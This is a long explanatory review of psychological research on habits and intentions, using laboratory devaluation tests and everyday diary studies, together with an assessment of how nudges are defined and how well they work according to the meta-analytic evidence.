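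Failed devaluation is therefore the better explanation, though probably not a complete one. Correlations of this size leave most of the variation between people unexplained. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also changed the reward and the method of devaluation at the same time, and they had no comparison group that earned food and then ate until full. An explicit warning about losing money may have encouraged people to think about what they were doing.

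There is also some evidence that longer training matters outside the laboratory. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) put a game on the phones of 133 people, who could open it whenever they liked. Each visit cost a little gold, and on about one visit in three the player found a larger amount, which was worth real money. Some players got a message on the third day, and others on the tenth, that their warehouse was full, so further visits that day could only lose gold.

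Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that visits fell by about 88% from the day before in the group with short training, and by 77% and 72% in two groups with longer training. Habit theory predicts a smaller drop after longer training, but the difference did not appear when the researchers scored each person's sensitivity and compared the groups' averages (0.47 and 0.45, where 1 means stopping completely). Even in the analysis more favourable to habit theory, people with ten days of practice gave up most of their visits as soon as the visits became pointless.

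### Contingency degradation

Another way to test for habit is to leave the reward as desirable as ever but make the action a bad way of getting it. Psychologists call this *contingency degradation*. They measure the contingency between an action and a reward as

ΔP = P(reward | action) − P(reward | no action).

If ΔP is positive, acting makes the reward more likely. If it is negative, the person does better by doing nothing.

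In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used this method in three experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students. During training, pressing a key when a shape appeared earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. The students practised with one shape for 24 two-minute blocks over three days and with another for only six. The researchers then gave coins 90% of the time when students did not press, while pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, so ΔP fell to −0.3.

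A strong habit should have kept people pressing for the shape they had practised with most. In the first experiment, students had pressed in about 90% of the available one-second windows during training. After the change, they pressed in 38% of them for the heavily practised shape and 36% for the other. Extra practice also had no significant effect in the two later experiments. Students who kept pressing tended to still believe that it helped, so some of the apparent habits again came from people pursuing the reward on a mistaken belief.

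### Testing people before they have time to think

These null results may mean that three days of practice created no habit, or that people formed one but overrode it, which most of the tests gave them plenty of time to do. Hardwick and colleagues designed a *forced-response* test in 2019 to tell these possibilities apart. It relies on the idea that a cue prepares a familiar response faster than a person can work out a new one.

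People first practised giving a set response to each of several images. The researchers then changed some of the pairings, a procedure called *remapping*, and participants learned the new ones. In the test, people heard four evenly spaced tones and had to respond on the fourth. The image appeared at an unpredictable moment before the fourth tone, so the researchers could control how long each person had to prepare. When people had roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, those with more practice gave the old response more often. With more time, the effect of practice disappeared.

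*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports a similar pattern when people switched between two sets of learned responses. Those with extensive practice tended to favour the more familiar set when they responded after about half a second to a second, but this bias had mostly disappeared by 2.5 to 3 seconds. If the extra practice had merely tired people or weakened their self-control, we would expect the bias to last longer.

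Rafei and colleagues asked whether time pressure would also reveal habits in an outcome devaluation test. They trained two groups, of 29 and 28 people, in the same game. Each person completed 1,440 trials over six days, helping a character called Sam contact four organisations by phone or bicycle. Sam liked meeting people and being in nature, so the right choice earned points and a picture of either faces or a landscape.

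In the final test, both groups had between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds to prepare each response. The remapping group learned that two organisations now preferred the other method of contact. The devaluation group learned that Sam had grown bored of either people or nature, and that they should stop contacting the organisations that provided it.

In the remapping group, people with less than half a second to prepare were right 89% of the time when the old response was still correct, but only 64% of the time when the correct response had changed. With more time, they gave the old response to the changed organisations less often. The rate fell by 19 percentage points when they had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and by 28 points when they had more than 1.1 seconds. Some of the early errors must have been guesses, because there were only two possible responses, but guessing alone should have caused about as many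 errors with the unchanged organisations.

In the devaluation group, responses for the devalued outcome rose slightly as people had more time. Most of the rise came from two participants who did the opposite of what they were told. People were also less likely to respond at all when they had little time, which may have hidden some habitual responses. To correct for this, the researchers compared how often people responded for the two outcomes. On this measure, apparent habit fell with time, but far less than in the remapping group.

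The weaker result may reflect how well people knew the outcomes. Over the six days, their accuracy in matching organisations to outcomes fell from 93% to 79%, and people who knew less tended to show more apparent habit. The researchers retrained them before the test but did not check whether they had stopped valuing the outcome on Sam's behalf. The study also had no group with less training, so it cannot show how much of either effect came from practice.

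The two tests also differ in that remapping requires people to replace an old response with a new one, while devaluation only requires them to hold it back. Work by Du and Haith suggests that practice makes the choice of response habitual more readily than the decision to respond at all. When they tested people's ability to hold back, they found an effect of long practice only with associations that people had learned outside the laboratory, such as A with 1 and B with 2. This could help explain the contingency degradation results, since those students also only had to stop pressing.

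### Laboratory habits and everyday ones

Together, these experiments give good evidence that a practised response can occur before a person has had time to choose a different one, but little evidence that a few days of practice can make people keep ignoring the consequences of their actions. The practice may have been too short, given how long everyday habits seem to take to form, and a testing room lacks most of the cues in a person's home.

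De Wit and colleagues describe a field experiment which suggests that a familiar place matters to habits. Moviegoers with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat it there even when it was stale. In a meeting room, habit strength did not predict how much stale popcorn people ate.

Daily life also gives people more chances to interrupt themselves than a forced-response test does. As Gardner and colleagues point out, a smoker can stop before reaching for a cigarette, or after picking it up but before lighting it. They argue that people are more likely to act on habit against their intentions when tired or distracted, but that occasional slips are not evidence that habit will override a firm intention for months.

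Habit could plausibly explain the next flick of the thumb by the woman in bed, which takes a fraction of a second. It explains an hour of scrolling less completely, because she could have stopped many times. Before blaming habit for the whole hour, we would need to know whether she still wanted what she was getting from the phone.

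## How far habit and intention drive everyday behaviour

People report starting about two-thirds of their everyday activities automatically, and say that about three-quarters of what they do fits their intentions. Both can be true because people often intend to do what they do out of habit. The evidence that strong habits override conflicting intentions is weaker than it first appears, although psychologists have long expected them to do so.

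### A week of everyday activities

In *How habitual is everyday life*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) texted 105 adults in Australia and the UK six times a day, at unpredictable moments, for a week. Each time, participants described what they were doing and reported whether they had started it automatically (habitual instigation), whether they were carrying it out automatically (habitual execution), and whether they had intended to do it. They submitted around 3,755 reports in total, according to the website Silicon Canals.

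Participants rated 65% of their activities as started by habit, 88% as carried out with the help of habit, and 76% as matching an intention. These patterns did not depend on demographic characteristics.

The 88% figure is less striking than it looks because, as Silicon Canals explains, an activity counted as habitually executed if habit eased any part of it. Almost any activity an adult has done before would qualify. For example, a jogger watching for the next turn on an unfamiliar route still moves their legs without thinking about each step.

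The 65% figure is more informative, because it concerns how people came to do one thing rather than another. But it depends on where the researchers drew the line between habitual and not habitual. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had begun the activity "automatically" and "without thinking". *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) reports an average rating of 4.34, only just above the midpoint of 4, for what appears to be the same data, since it also has 105 participants and 3,755 reports. The typical activity therefore felt somewhat automatic, which the phrase "two-thirds of life on autopilot" does not convey.

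Combining the answers about starting an activity with those about intention gives four groups. The first three percentages below are published figures, and the last is 100% minus their sum.

| | Matched an intention | Did not match an intention |
|---|---|---|
| Started out of habit | 46% | 17% |
| Not started out of habit | 30% | 7% |

(The top row adds up to 63%, not 65%. Rounding does not quite explain the difference, but it is too small to matter here.)

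About 46% of activities were both started out of habit and intended, which is roughly the overlap we would expect simply because habit and intention are both common. If the two were unrelated, the share would be about 0.65 × 0.76, or 49%, slightly above the 46% the researchers found. Going by the table, people intended about 73% of the activities they started out of habit and 81% of the others. The universities' press release, AlphaGalileo's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study*, treats the 46% as a sign that people form habits that support their goals. People do sometimes build habits on purpose, but the figure cannot show this.

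The 17% is also an upper limit on how often people in these reports acted out of habit against an intention, because it includes actions they had neither intended nor resolved to avoid. The woman who scrolls at midnight after resolving to sleep belongs in that group, but so does someone who hums while washing up with no intention either way.

### Why exercise differs

Exercise was an exception. People were more likely to start it out of habit than other activities, and less likely to carry it out habitually.

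Habit can prompt people to exercise, because many do so at a fixed time or after a regular event such as leaving work, which gives the habit a reliable cue. Running still takes deliberate effort, because a runner has to judge their pace and keep going when it becomes unpleasant. *Some habits are more work than others* reports that people use more deliberate strategies to manage complex behaviours than simple ones, even when the habit is well established.

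The method may also have exaggerated how often exercise starts habitually. A text message sent at a random moment is far more likely to reach someone during a run if they run five times a week than if they run once a month, and people who intend to run but don't are never recorded as exercising. The finding therefore describes the exercise that takes place, much of it probably by regular exercisers, rather than how most people get themselves to exercise.

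Starting exercise out of habit (habitual instigation) seems to matter more for keeping it up than carrying it out habitually (habitual execution). *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* describes work by Phillips and Gardner in which habitual instigation predicted how much people exercised, while habitual execution did not. A well-practised stretching sequence doesn't help someone who never starts a session, although it might make the next one more appealing.

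### Repetition as a measure of habit

An older and lower estimate comes from *Habits in Everyday Life* (Wood, Quinn and Kashy, 2002), which reports two diary studies of students at Texas A&M University. The students had watches that chimed every hour, and at each chime they wrote down what they were doing, thinking and feeling. In the first study, 70 students kept the diary for one day and recorded one activity at a time. In the second, 209 students kept it for two days and could list several activities at once.

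Wood and colleagues counted an activity as a habit if the student did it "just about every day" and "usually in the same location". Habits made up 35% of activities in the first study and 43% in the second. They had expected the second figure to be higher, because someone who can name only one activity will probably choose the one that needs their attention. *Changing circumstances disrupting habits* (Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt, 2005) cites 47% from a later diary study of people outside the university. *Habits a repeat performance* (Neal, Wood and Quinn, 2006) summarises the student and community results as approximately 45%.

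This research defines a habit only by how often a behaviour is repeated in a stable place. By this measure, a student who wonders every morning whether to go to the same nine o'clock lecture, and goes, has a habit, but someone who always plays football on Saturdays without deliberating does not, because once a week is too seldom. The research therefore does not show that people perform about half of their behaviour automatically, although other writers have since cited it as doing so.

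Washing and dressing (88%) and going to bed or getting up (81%) qualified most often. Only 32% of school work and 21% of cleaning qualified.

Wood and colleagues checked whether students thought less about what they were doing when the activity was habitual. Two raters compared each activity with the student's thoughts at the time. A student who thought about how good the bread was while eating had their mind on the activity, but one who thought about a maths test while driving home did not. In the first study, students' minds were elsewhere during 60% of habitual activities and 29% of other activities. In the second, the figures were 51% and 36%.

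This difference could arise partly because the things people do every day, such as brushing their teeth, are easy anyway. So the researchers looked separately at watching television and driving, which some students did habitually and others did not. Students' minds wandered 64% of the time when these activities were habitual and 46% of the time when they were not, so practice in a familiar place seems to free people's attention. Still, in both studies students were thinking about what they were doing during at least 40% of their habitual activities. Students can also intend to do something that needs little attention, so a wandering mind does not show that the activity was unintended.

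*The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)* measures habit differently, by how regularly someone does something when they have the chance. By this measure, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the light every time you leave a room. The 2002 figure of 43% measures daily repetition in one place, while the 2025 figure of 65% measures how automatic an activity felt, so the increase is not evidence that life has become more habitual.

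### Whether people can tell that they acted automatically

People who report whether they did something without thinking have to look back over the last few moments and judge whether they made a decision. They may forget a brief decision and wrongly call the activity automatic, or they may think of a good reason for what they did and assume that it moved them. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often do not know what caused their own behaviour.

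McLaurin and colleagues defend the questions, which come from a widely used scale, the Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index. The full version has four items, including "I start doing before I realize I'm doing it". They argue that people can answer without observing a habit at work, because researchers infer habit from reported "symptoms", such as not having had to think. This is a reasonable defence of the scale as a measure of automaticity, but other automatic processes have the same symptoms. Someone who grabs a biscuit on a sudden craving might also agree that they did it without thinking. The 65% figure is therefore better evidence about automatic motivation in general than about habit.

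More direct measures would help, but laboratory tests are hard to use in daily life. Researchers cannot easily remove the value a person places on a morning shower, for example. In *The Habit Impulse*, Leeho, Gardner and colleagues (2026) examined whether the impulse between a cue and a habitual action can be detected. They found the existing evidence inconclusive, because when a study finds nothing, the impulse may be absent or the instruments may be too crude.

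People may underestimate the role of habit when they explain what they do. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied helping behaviour in an online experiment with 809 adults, and coffee drinking among 112 college students who reported on it as they went about their lives. In both studies, habit strength predicted behaviour as well as or better than inner states such as mood. Yet participants emphasised inner states when they explained their behaviour. For example, a student might say that they had coffee because they were tired, when they have it every morning, tired or not. Participants made the same mistake when they were rewarded for accuracy, and when they explained other people's behaviour.

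If people also give intentions too much credit, Rebar and colleagues' figure of 76% is too high. This is more likely because they asked whether people had a plan or a goal, and someone could say yes because of a resolution made months ago. The same bias would make the 65% figure too low, as would the delay in answering a text message, which makes it hard to catch someone locking a door or switching on a light. But the bias cannot be overwhelming, because participants were free to deny acting automatically and still said they had done so most of the time.

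Mazar and Wood's results also leave open how far habit caused the behaviour. A person who drinks coffee every morning probably likes coffee, and that could explain both the past cups and the next one. The psychologist Icek Ajzen has similarly objected to research that infers habit from past behaviour, since whatever caused the behaviour before may still be causing it. Moods also tend to be at a disadvantage as predictors compared with anything stable, because they change from hour to hour.

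A goal and a habit can both contribute to the same act. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) discuss the example of a professor who walks up to the doorway they have used for years, despite knowing that it is closed for renovation. If a colleague asked, the professor could truthfully say they were going to their office. That goal explains why they walked towards the building, but habit explains why they chose the wrong door. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on this work, argues that Wood and colleagues dismiss goal-based explanations too easily. The example suggests why the dispute is hard to settle by asking people, since they can give a true reason for an act without mentioning the habit that shaped it.

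### Whether sleepy people act more from habit

Acting on a plan takes attention, so people might rely more on habit when they are tired. McLaurin and colleagues tested this by asking participants to rate their sleepiness from 1 to 10 at each text message.

When people were sleepier than usual for them, what they were doing tended to be slightly more habitual. Each extra point of sleepiness went with a rise of 0.14 on the seven-point habit scale, so if the woman with the phone were three points sleepier than usual at midnight, we would expect her habit rating to be only about 0.4 points higher. Changes in sleepiness accounted for 2% of the variation in how habitual people's activities were. People who were sleepier than others over the week did not act more habitually.

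McLaurin and colleagues suggest that sleepiness makes people rely on habit, but a simpler explanation is the time of day. People tend to be sleepy soon after waking and shortly before bed, which is when they wash, dress and brush their teeth. These are also the activities that students in the 2002 diaries most often did every day in the same place. McLaurin and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, country and sleep quality, but not for the time of day, so daily routine could account for much of an already small effect.

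### When habit and intention conflict

In 1977, the psychologist Harry Triandis proposed that intentions have less influence on behaviour as habits become stronger. The usual explanation is that a cue triggers the habitual response before the person can act on a different intention. Researchers test the idea with an equation of this form:

behaviour = a + b₁ × intention + b₂ × habit + b₃ × (intention × habit)

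The effect of a one-unit increase in intention is b₁ + b₃ × habit. If b₃ has the opposite sign to b₁, intention matters less as habit grows stronger, as Triandis predicted. If b₃ is zero, intention matters equally at every level of habit.

In a review of research on diet and physical activity, eight of nine tests supported the prediction that strong habits override intentions. But Gardner, Corbridge and McGowan (2015), in *Do habits always override intentions*, point out a flaw in most of this work. Researchers usually measured a habit and an intention to do the same thing, such as exercise. People generally acquire an exercise habit by repeatedly doing what they intended, so nearly everyone with a strong habit also has a strong intention. The equation can still estimate what people with a strong habit and a weak intention will do, but that estimate is based on very few people. A weak intention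 to exercise is also not the same as an intention not to exercise.

Gardner and colleagues studied what happens when a habit conflicts with an intention. They asked 239 adults, mostly in the UK, how automatically they ate unhealthy snacks and how firmly they intended to avoid them over the next two weeks. At the end of that period, participants reported how often they had eaten 21 snack foods, 14 of which the researchers classed as unhealthy, and in what portions.

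Both habit and intention predicted what people ate, with standardised coefficients of 0.23 for habit and −0.17 for the intention to avoid snacks. If habit weakened the effect of intention, as the theory predicts, the interaction coefficient b₃ would be positive. It was −0.08, which was not significantly different from zero. A firm intention helped people with strong snacking habits at least as much as it helped others.

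This study does not refute the theory. Snacking habits and intentions to avoid snacks were only weakly related (a correlation of −0.18), which means many participants probably did not have both a strong habit and a strong intention to resist it. The sample may also have been too small to detect a weak interaction. And because the researchers added up two weeks of snacks, they could not see what happened on any one occasion. Someone who resisted snacks every afternoon but gave in every night would have a middling total.

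A meta-analysis of 267 studies is consistent with the snacking study. In *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior*, Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) found that habit and intention each predicted behaviour independently of the other. Habit was a better predictor when the behaviour was simple or when people had more opportunity to make it habitual. If habit displaces intention, intention should have been a worse predictor for those same behaviours, but the researchers found no such pattern. Ouellette and Wood did find one in a 1998 meta-analysis, but they inferred habit from past behaviour, so Ajzen's objection applies to their result.

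People can also stop themselves from acting on an unwanted habit. In *Can't control yourself*, Quinn, Pascoe and colleagues (2010) asked students to keep a diary of how they did this. Gardner and colleagues report that watching closely for the unwanted behaviour in places where it tended to occur worked best, and that distraction helped a little. They also describe a project in which drivers planned each journey in a diary and considered other ways to travel. The drivers who reported the strongest driving habits cut their car use most. They may have had more driving to cut, but their habits did not make planning useless.

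Habit may matter more when an intention lapses than when it is firm. Gardner and colleagues cite experiments in which people were less able to block unwanted habits when their self-control was low. *An app with brief behavioural support to promote physical activity*, the plan for a trial with people who have had cancer, cites evidence that habits predict behaviour particularly on days when a person's intention is weaker than usual. This would explain why surveys that ask about intention only once tend to miss the effect, because they compare people with stronger and weaker habits, while the theory describes what happens within one person from moment to moment.

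### Intentions that people do not carry out

The 76% figure is the share of activities that matched an intention, not the share of intentions that people carried out. Suppose the woman plans a run, a call to her mother and an early night, and manages none of them. She cooks, answers some emails and watches a series, all of which she also meant to do. Text messages sent that evening would record only intended activities, although three of her plans had failed.

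Researchers who study the *intention–behaviour gap* measure how often people act on their intentions. A recent review of research on physical activity puts the gap at about 48%. According to PRIME theory, one reason for the gap is that a plan has no effect unless the person remembers it and still wants to act on it when the time comes.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intention to Enactment*, surveyed 1,670 undergraduates at ten Chinese universities three times, about two weeks apart. In the second survey, 1,119 students said they intended to exercise regularly, meaning at least three times a week for at least 20 minutes. In the third, 35% of them said they were not doing so.

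That percentage depends on who counts as intending to exercise. It fell to 18% with a stricter threshold for intention and rose to 40% with a looser one. The students had also been asked about their intentions for the next month, so some who had apparently failed after two weeks may have started later.

Students who intended to exercise were more likely to be doing so if they had planned when, where and how, if exercise felt more automatic to them, and if their intention was stronger. Planning for obstacles made no additional difference. The role of habit is uncertain, because Han and colleagues did not measure how much the students were already exercising. Those who called exercise automatic in the first survey may simply have been regular exercisers who carried on. The researchers found that planning worked no differently for students with stronger habits, but they did not test Triandis's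 prediction about intention.

Only about 138 of the 1,670 students in the survey exercised regularly without much intention to do so. Some may have exercised from habit, and others because a friend took them along. Studies of exercise would need large numbers of such people to test whether habit can replace intention.

Samuelson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-regulatory moderators of the intention–behavior gap in physical activity*, looked at much shorter intervals. Over a year, 228 Americans aged 18 to 29 wore smartwatches and answered hourly surveys during repeated four-day periods. Some surveys asked whether they were going to walk or exercise in the next hour, and the watch recorded how much they then moved. Jekauc (2025) recommends this approach of studying the gap between intention and behaviour by following the same people closely over time.

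Movement averaged 14.3 units a minute in the hour after people said they intended to be active and 9.5 after they said they did not. The same person also tended to move more after forming an intention than when they had none. The link between intention and movement was stronger when people felt less focused than usual, and among those who made less use of rewards or support from others to keep themselves active. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that a definite intention for the next hour can compensate for having fewer of these resources.

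That explanation is tentative, because the researchers tested 34 such interactions without formally correcting for the number of tests, and everyone in the study already met exercise guidelines or planned to. They also did not measure habit. But their results count against the idea that intentions help only people with good self-control.

The analysis left out answers from about 47% of the occasions when the question appeared, in which people said that they had not thought about it, were still deciding, or were already walking or exercising. Much of the time, then, people may have no intention about the next hour for a habit to override.

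### What the "autopilot" claim gets right and wrong

The claim that most everyday behaviour is automatic is much older than this research. In 1899, the psychologist William James guessed that at least 99% of human activity was automatic. People do begin many activities without weighing alternatives, and they can get through a familiar routine while thinking about something else.

But the claim in the press release's headline, that autopilot and "not choice" dictates our actions, goes well beyond the evidence. Participants reported whether they had started an activity without thinking, not whether they could have stopped. A person who chose to cycle to work, and still wants to, has not lost that choice just because they no longer think about it each morning.

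Counting activities also gives each one the same weight. Accepting a job takes a few minutes and can shape years of someone's life, but a study that texts people at random times will almost never catch them doing it. In the second of the 2002 diary studies, students rated their habitual activities as less important to their personal goals than their other activities, by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale. Habit could start most of what people do in a week and still have much less influence on their larger decisions.

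The claim can also lead to poor advice, because it suggests that people could change their behaviour just by removing its cues. According to Silicon Canals, Rebar and colleagues think this will probably work only for people who already want to stop. Leaving her phone in the kitchen may be enough if the woman picks it up at midnight purely out of habit, but if she also wants to see the next episode, she may get out of bed and fetch it.

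## Which nudges work through automatic motivation, and how well

A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. Some nudges rely on automatic motivation, but defaults, the kind researchers have studied most in disclosure experiments, can also work by giving people something to think about. The average effect of nudging is probably small. Some nudges have a much larger effect, but researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

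### What counts as a nudge

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They defined it as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. In *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (2013), Hansen and Jespersen point out that a powerful electric shock would count as a nudge under this definition, because it costs no money. They therefore follow Hausman and Welch, who also exclude anything that makes an option take appreciably more time or trouble, or attract appreciably more social disapproval.

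If the phone of the woman who scrolls at midnight turned its screen grey at eleven, and she could restore the colour with one tap, that would be a nudge. Paying her for every night she is asleep by eleven would be an incentive, and requiring her to hand in her phone would be an order. An article on the effects of short sleep would be an argument, because it gives her reasons without changing the phone. The line between nudges and arguments is not sharp, though. Hansen and Jespersen count calorie figures on a menu as a nudge, and those also give people a reason.

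Deceptive interfaces are harder to exclude. An exit button buried under six menus would fail Hausman and Welch's test because it would make leaving more trouble. But a false message that all her friends are still online removes no option and makes leaving no more trouble, so it meets the definition. This is better called deception, because she would be choosing on a false belief, but some standard examples of nudges also mislead people briefly. For example, road planners in Philadelphia put images of speed bumps on half a mile of flat road, and Hansen and Jespersen report that average speeds fell from 38 to 23 miles per hour within a month.

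An intervention with a selfish purpose can also count as a nudge. Hansen gives the example in Policy Options (2013) of a McDonald's cashier who asks whether the customer wants a large meal.

### Hansen and Jespersen's two questions

Hansen and Jespersen think every nudge acts on automatic processes, but that some also prompt reflection. They sort nudges into four kinds, based on whether the nudge changes behaviour with or without the person's reflection and whether it is *transparent*, meaning that someone who encounters it could reasonably be expected to work out what it is for and how it works.

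| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Works with reflection | "Look right" painted on London streets | A doctor's choice of words when describing the risks of a treatment |
| Works without reflection | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Smaller plates in a cafeteria |

Words painted on the road catch a pedestrian's eye automatically, but the pedestrian then decides to check for traffic. Music on a plane calms passengers without any decision on their part, though they can easily guess why the airline plays it. A patient who hears that 90 in 100 people survive an operation may feel better about it than one who hears that 10 in 100 die. Both patients deliberate, but the wording has already affected how they feel about the facts, and few would notice. People given smaller plates still fill them and finish the food, so they eat less without realising why.

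The plate example comes from the food researcher Brian Wansink, who reported a 22% drop in calories. Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. The example still illustrates the category, but there is little reason to trust the 22% figure.

Hansen and Jespersen sorted their examples by judgement and did not measure what people were thinking. They class the picture of a fly in a urinal as a nudge that works with reflection because they think it prompts a conscious decision to aim, though they admit that nobody has checked this in a brain scanner. A man could easily aim at the fly without consciously deciding to. They also describe automatic thinking as fast, effortless, unconscious and uncontrolled, but a process often has some of these features without the others. Their first question is more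 useful if we limit it to whether deliberation helps to produce the behaviour.

A nudge's transparency can also change with experience. In *The Transparency of Nudging*, Pajmon and Strle distinguish nudges that people can recognise in advance from those they recognise only after reacting. A visitor recognises a fake speed bump only after reacting to it, but someone who drives the road every day expects it and may ignore it.

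### Why defaults are hard to place

A default is what happens if a person does nothing. Under automatic enrolment, for example, an employer puts new staff into a pension plan unless they opt out. Booking someone a flu vaccination is not a default in this strict sense, because a person who does nothing will stay unvaccinated.

Hansen and Jespersen call default double-sided printing transparent, because people notice the result as soon as they pick up the page, and opt-out organ donation non-transparent, because few people ever think about how the register works. They assume that both defaults work without reflection. This is still a common way to classify defaults, and Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) use it in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* to test how AI shopping agents respond to nudges.

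But an employee might stay in the pension plan for very different reasons:

- **Inertia.** The employee never gets round to the form. *Autonomy of the Nudged* gives this as the usual explanation of automatic enrolment.
- **Implied advice.** The employee assumes that the company chose the plan because it is sensible, and takes the hint.
- **A decision to save effort.** The employee reckons that comparing plans would take an evening and that the default is probably good enough.

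Of the explanations for why defaults work, only inertia clearly involves no reflection. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) cites experimental evidence for several others. For instance, people may take the default as a sign of what others do, or use it as a reference point for judging the alternatives.

The pension records look the same under every explanation, so researchers would have to change something to tell the explanations apart. They could tell staff that a computer had picked the plan at random, which would remove the implied advice. They could also make the plan clearly worse, a test much like outcome devaluation. People who had decided that switching was not worth an evening should then reconsider, while those who had never thought about it would stay.

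Inertia also makes it harder to say what counts as a nudge, because it works partly through the trouble of opting out. Ticking a box is too little trouble to matter. But if opting out took two letters and a phone call, the employer would be making that option harder to choose, and the scheme would no longer be a nudge.

### The dispute over how well nudges work

In the best-known estimate, Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined 447 results from 212 publications and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43, meaning that nudged groups differed from control groups by 0.43 standard deviations. If outcomes follow a bell curve, the average person in the nudged group would score higher than about 67% of the control group, compared with 50% if nudging did nothing.

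Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which inflates these averages. Statisticians try to correct for this by using the pattern of published results to estimate what is missing. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022), this correction reduced the average to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) used a different model and also found an average near zero. *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2022) found that the low end of the distribution of effects seemed to have been cut off, and concluded that nudges work in limited cases rather than in general.

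Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes how people have interpreted these corrections. About 91% of the published estimates are positive. The correction models assume that the true effects of different nudges follow a bell curve, so if the centre is near zero, about half of all nudges must backfire. Since hardly any published results are negative, the models imply that researchers left the negative ones unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired.

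This is a good objection to the title of Maier and colleagues' paper, because some nudges can work well even if the average effect is near zero. A less convincing argument from Replication Index is that the nudges with positive effects in Maier and colleagues' model still average 0.26. The upper half of any bell curve centred on zero has a positive average, about 0.8 of the standard deviation, so the 0.26 mostly reflects how much the effects of nudges vary. It does not help a policymaker who has to choose a nudge before knowing whether its effect will be positive.

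Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that the studies in the Mertens data are too different for their average to mean much, whether or not anyone corrects it for bias. In one of them, Diliberti and colleagues (2004) served larger portions in a cafeteria on some days, and customers ate more. The effect size was a very large 3.08, mainly because it is calculated by dividing by the variation in scores, and everyone who finished the main course got the same maximum score. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect size was about 0.80. It is also debatable whether serving people more food is a nudge.

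### Trials run by governments

DellaVigna and Linos avoided much of the publication problem by getting complete records from two American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government. Between 2015 and July 2019, these teams ran 165 trials involving more than 37 million people, and most of the results had never appeared in a paper. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

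Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, object that the 8.7-point average also mixes incomparable results and includes studies that do not properly test a nudge. That weakens the comparison, but the government figure is still the better guide to what an agency can expect from a typical letter or reminder. If a letter goes to 100,000 people, a 1.4-point increase means 1,400 more respond, which could easily justify the postage. DellaVigna and Linos excluded defaults, so their figures do not cover automatic enrolment.

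More recent reviews cover far more studies but have not settled the question. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Hu and colleagues (2025) that combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people. The average effect was 0.27. One correction for publication bias left it about the same (0.29), while another, which adjusts for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, reduced it to almost zero (0.004). Such corrections can go too far. Only three of the 14 meta-analyses had plans that were registered in advance.

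Kaiser, Kloidt, Mata and Hertwig (abstract in New Economics Papers, 2025) pooled reviews of nudges and other behavioural interventions and found an average effect of 0.063 after correction. Effects varied around this average by about twice its size. Messages about what other people do had less effect in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers 89 studies of health behaviour. Their small average effect disappeared after correction, leaving moderate evidence of no average effect.

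Together, these results suggest that 0.43 is much too high as a forecast of a new nudge's effect, but they do not justify saying that nudges never work.

### What makes a nudge more effective

There is only thin evidence that nudges have larger effects when they work without reflection, although this might be expected if nudges succeed by exploiting automatic processes. In Hu and colleagues' review, nudges that change the structure of a decision, including defaults, had an average effect of 0.40, compared with 0.23 for those that provide information, but the difference was not statistically reliable. In *The behavioral effects of nudge*, Li, Chen and Zhang (2023) classified 108 results from 40 studies using Hansen and Jespersen's two questions, whether a nudge engages reflection and whether it is transparent. Effects differed between the four resulting kinds of nudge, and the influence of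 reflection depended on transparency, so neither question alone predicts how well a nudge will work.

What people already want seems to matter more than their state of mind. The review *Nudgeability* (de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel, 2021) found that the effects of nudges depended on people's preferences, but not on their being in an unreflective state. It concludes that people cannot be nudged into something they do not want. Experiments in *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* found that information about other people's choices can steer those who have no clear preference.

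Motivation may also explain why the same nudge succeeds in one place and fails in another. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) lists pairs of studies with conflicting results on reminders and appeals to identity, and investigates whether people's prior motivation explains the conflicts. A reminder can help someone who meant to get vaccinated but forgot, but it does little for someone who is already vaccinated or has decided against it.

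De Ridder and colleagues take their finding as a reason to worry less about nudging. How reassuring it is depends on what "want" means. The woman in bed has thought about sleep and intends to sleep, so in that sense she wants to, but she also wants the next video, and a nudge towards either would be towards something she wants.

### Whether the effects last

A nudge that changes a single decision can have lasting results without changing the person's motivation. An employee who doesn't opt out of a pension plan on the first day may still be saving ten years later. But the woman has to get to sleep by eleven every night, and if the grey screen stopped appearing, she might soon go back to scrolling.

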